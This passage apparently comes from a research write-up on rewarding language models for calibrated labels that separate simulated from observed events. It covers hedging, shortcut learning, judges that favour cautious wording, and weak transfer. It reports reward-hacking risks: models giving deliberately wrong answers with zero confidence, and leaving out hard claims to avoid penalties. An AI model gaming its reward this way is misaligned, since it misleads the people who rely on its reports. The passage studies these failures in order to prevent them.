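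A model that loses points for wrong labels might learn to hedge. The recipe prevents the simplest form of hedging by not offering "uncertain" as a label. The model can still spread its probability evenly over the five statuses, but it then loses 0.8 points per claim, while it loses nothing for a confident correct label.

Leaving out claims is a subtler way to avoid mistakes. Damani and colleagues warn that when the reward depends only on calibration, large models may give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. A model that writes reports could similarly include only claims that are easy to label. To prevent this, the task reward, T, has to make leaving out a required claim score worse than including it. If T falls from 1 to 0 whenever a required claim is missing, the model loses 1 point for the omission. Including the claim lowers a calibrated model's expected reward by at most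 0.8, so the model scores better by including it and stating its doubt.

### Learning the format but not the distinction

A model could also score well by learning shortcuts. If every hypothetical document in training starts with "Imagine", the model may learn to write "hypothetical" whenever it sees that word. It would then mislabel an incident report that began "Imagine our surprise when the container fell".

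Some training documents should therefore use "imagine" and "suppose" when describing real events, and others should set up a scenario without either word. The developer should also test the model on phrases it never saw in training. Khalifa and colleagues checked for a similar shortcut. Their document IDs contained parts of people's surnames, so the model could have predicted an ID from the name in a question. They compared the model's top ten IDs for questions about different people with the same surname. The overlap averaged only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model wasn't relying mainly on surnames.

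Researchers can also check a model's hidden states to see whether training has taught it to distinguish simulated from observed events. If it has, a direction in those states that separates the two in river reports should also separate them in hospital records. If the direction works only on river reports, the model may instead have learned the vocabulary of flood modelling.

### Judges that reward cautious wording

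The recipe also needs to check the report's wording, because a model could give the right probabilities and still write a misleading report. If an AI judge is asked whether a report is "appropriately careful", it might score "the river may reportedly have reached 3.17 metres" higher than "the gauge read 3.17 metres". The model would then learn to add hedges instead of status markers.

The judge should instead answer a factual question, such as "According to this report, did the river reach 3.17 metres, or did that happen only in a model?" The software can then compare the answer with the log. Matched tasks also help, because a model that hedges every sentence will lose points on the version with a real gauge reading. The judge can still make mistakes, as Penman found with the general instruction that missed indirect belief, so people should check a sample of its answers.

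### Poor transfer to new settings

Poor transfer to new kinds of question may be the hardest failure to prevent. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on the others. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a similar model with a reward based only on the Brier score. The model's calibration error on general knowledge questions fell from 42 to 16 on a 100-point scale, but on maths problems it rose slightly, from 32 to 33. In maths, the model did get better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so some of what it learned transferred, even though its stated percentages were far off.

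The same problem affects training on broader traits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained to label river levels in reports may therefore still write "the river reached 3.17 metres" without a label when it saves a note to its own memory or writes a commit message.

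Training on more kinds of task should help, but to tell whether it has, a developer needs to test the model on kinds of task that were left out of training. For example, the developer could train the model on reports and summaries and test it on memory notes. If the model labels simulator results correctly in reports but not in notes, the developer can add notes to the training, but will then need a different kind of task for the next test.
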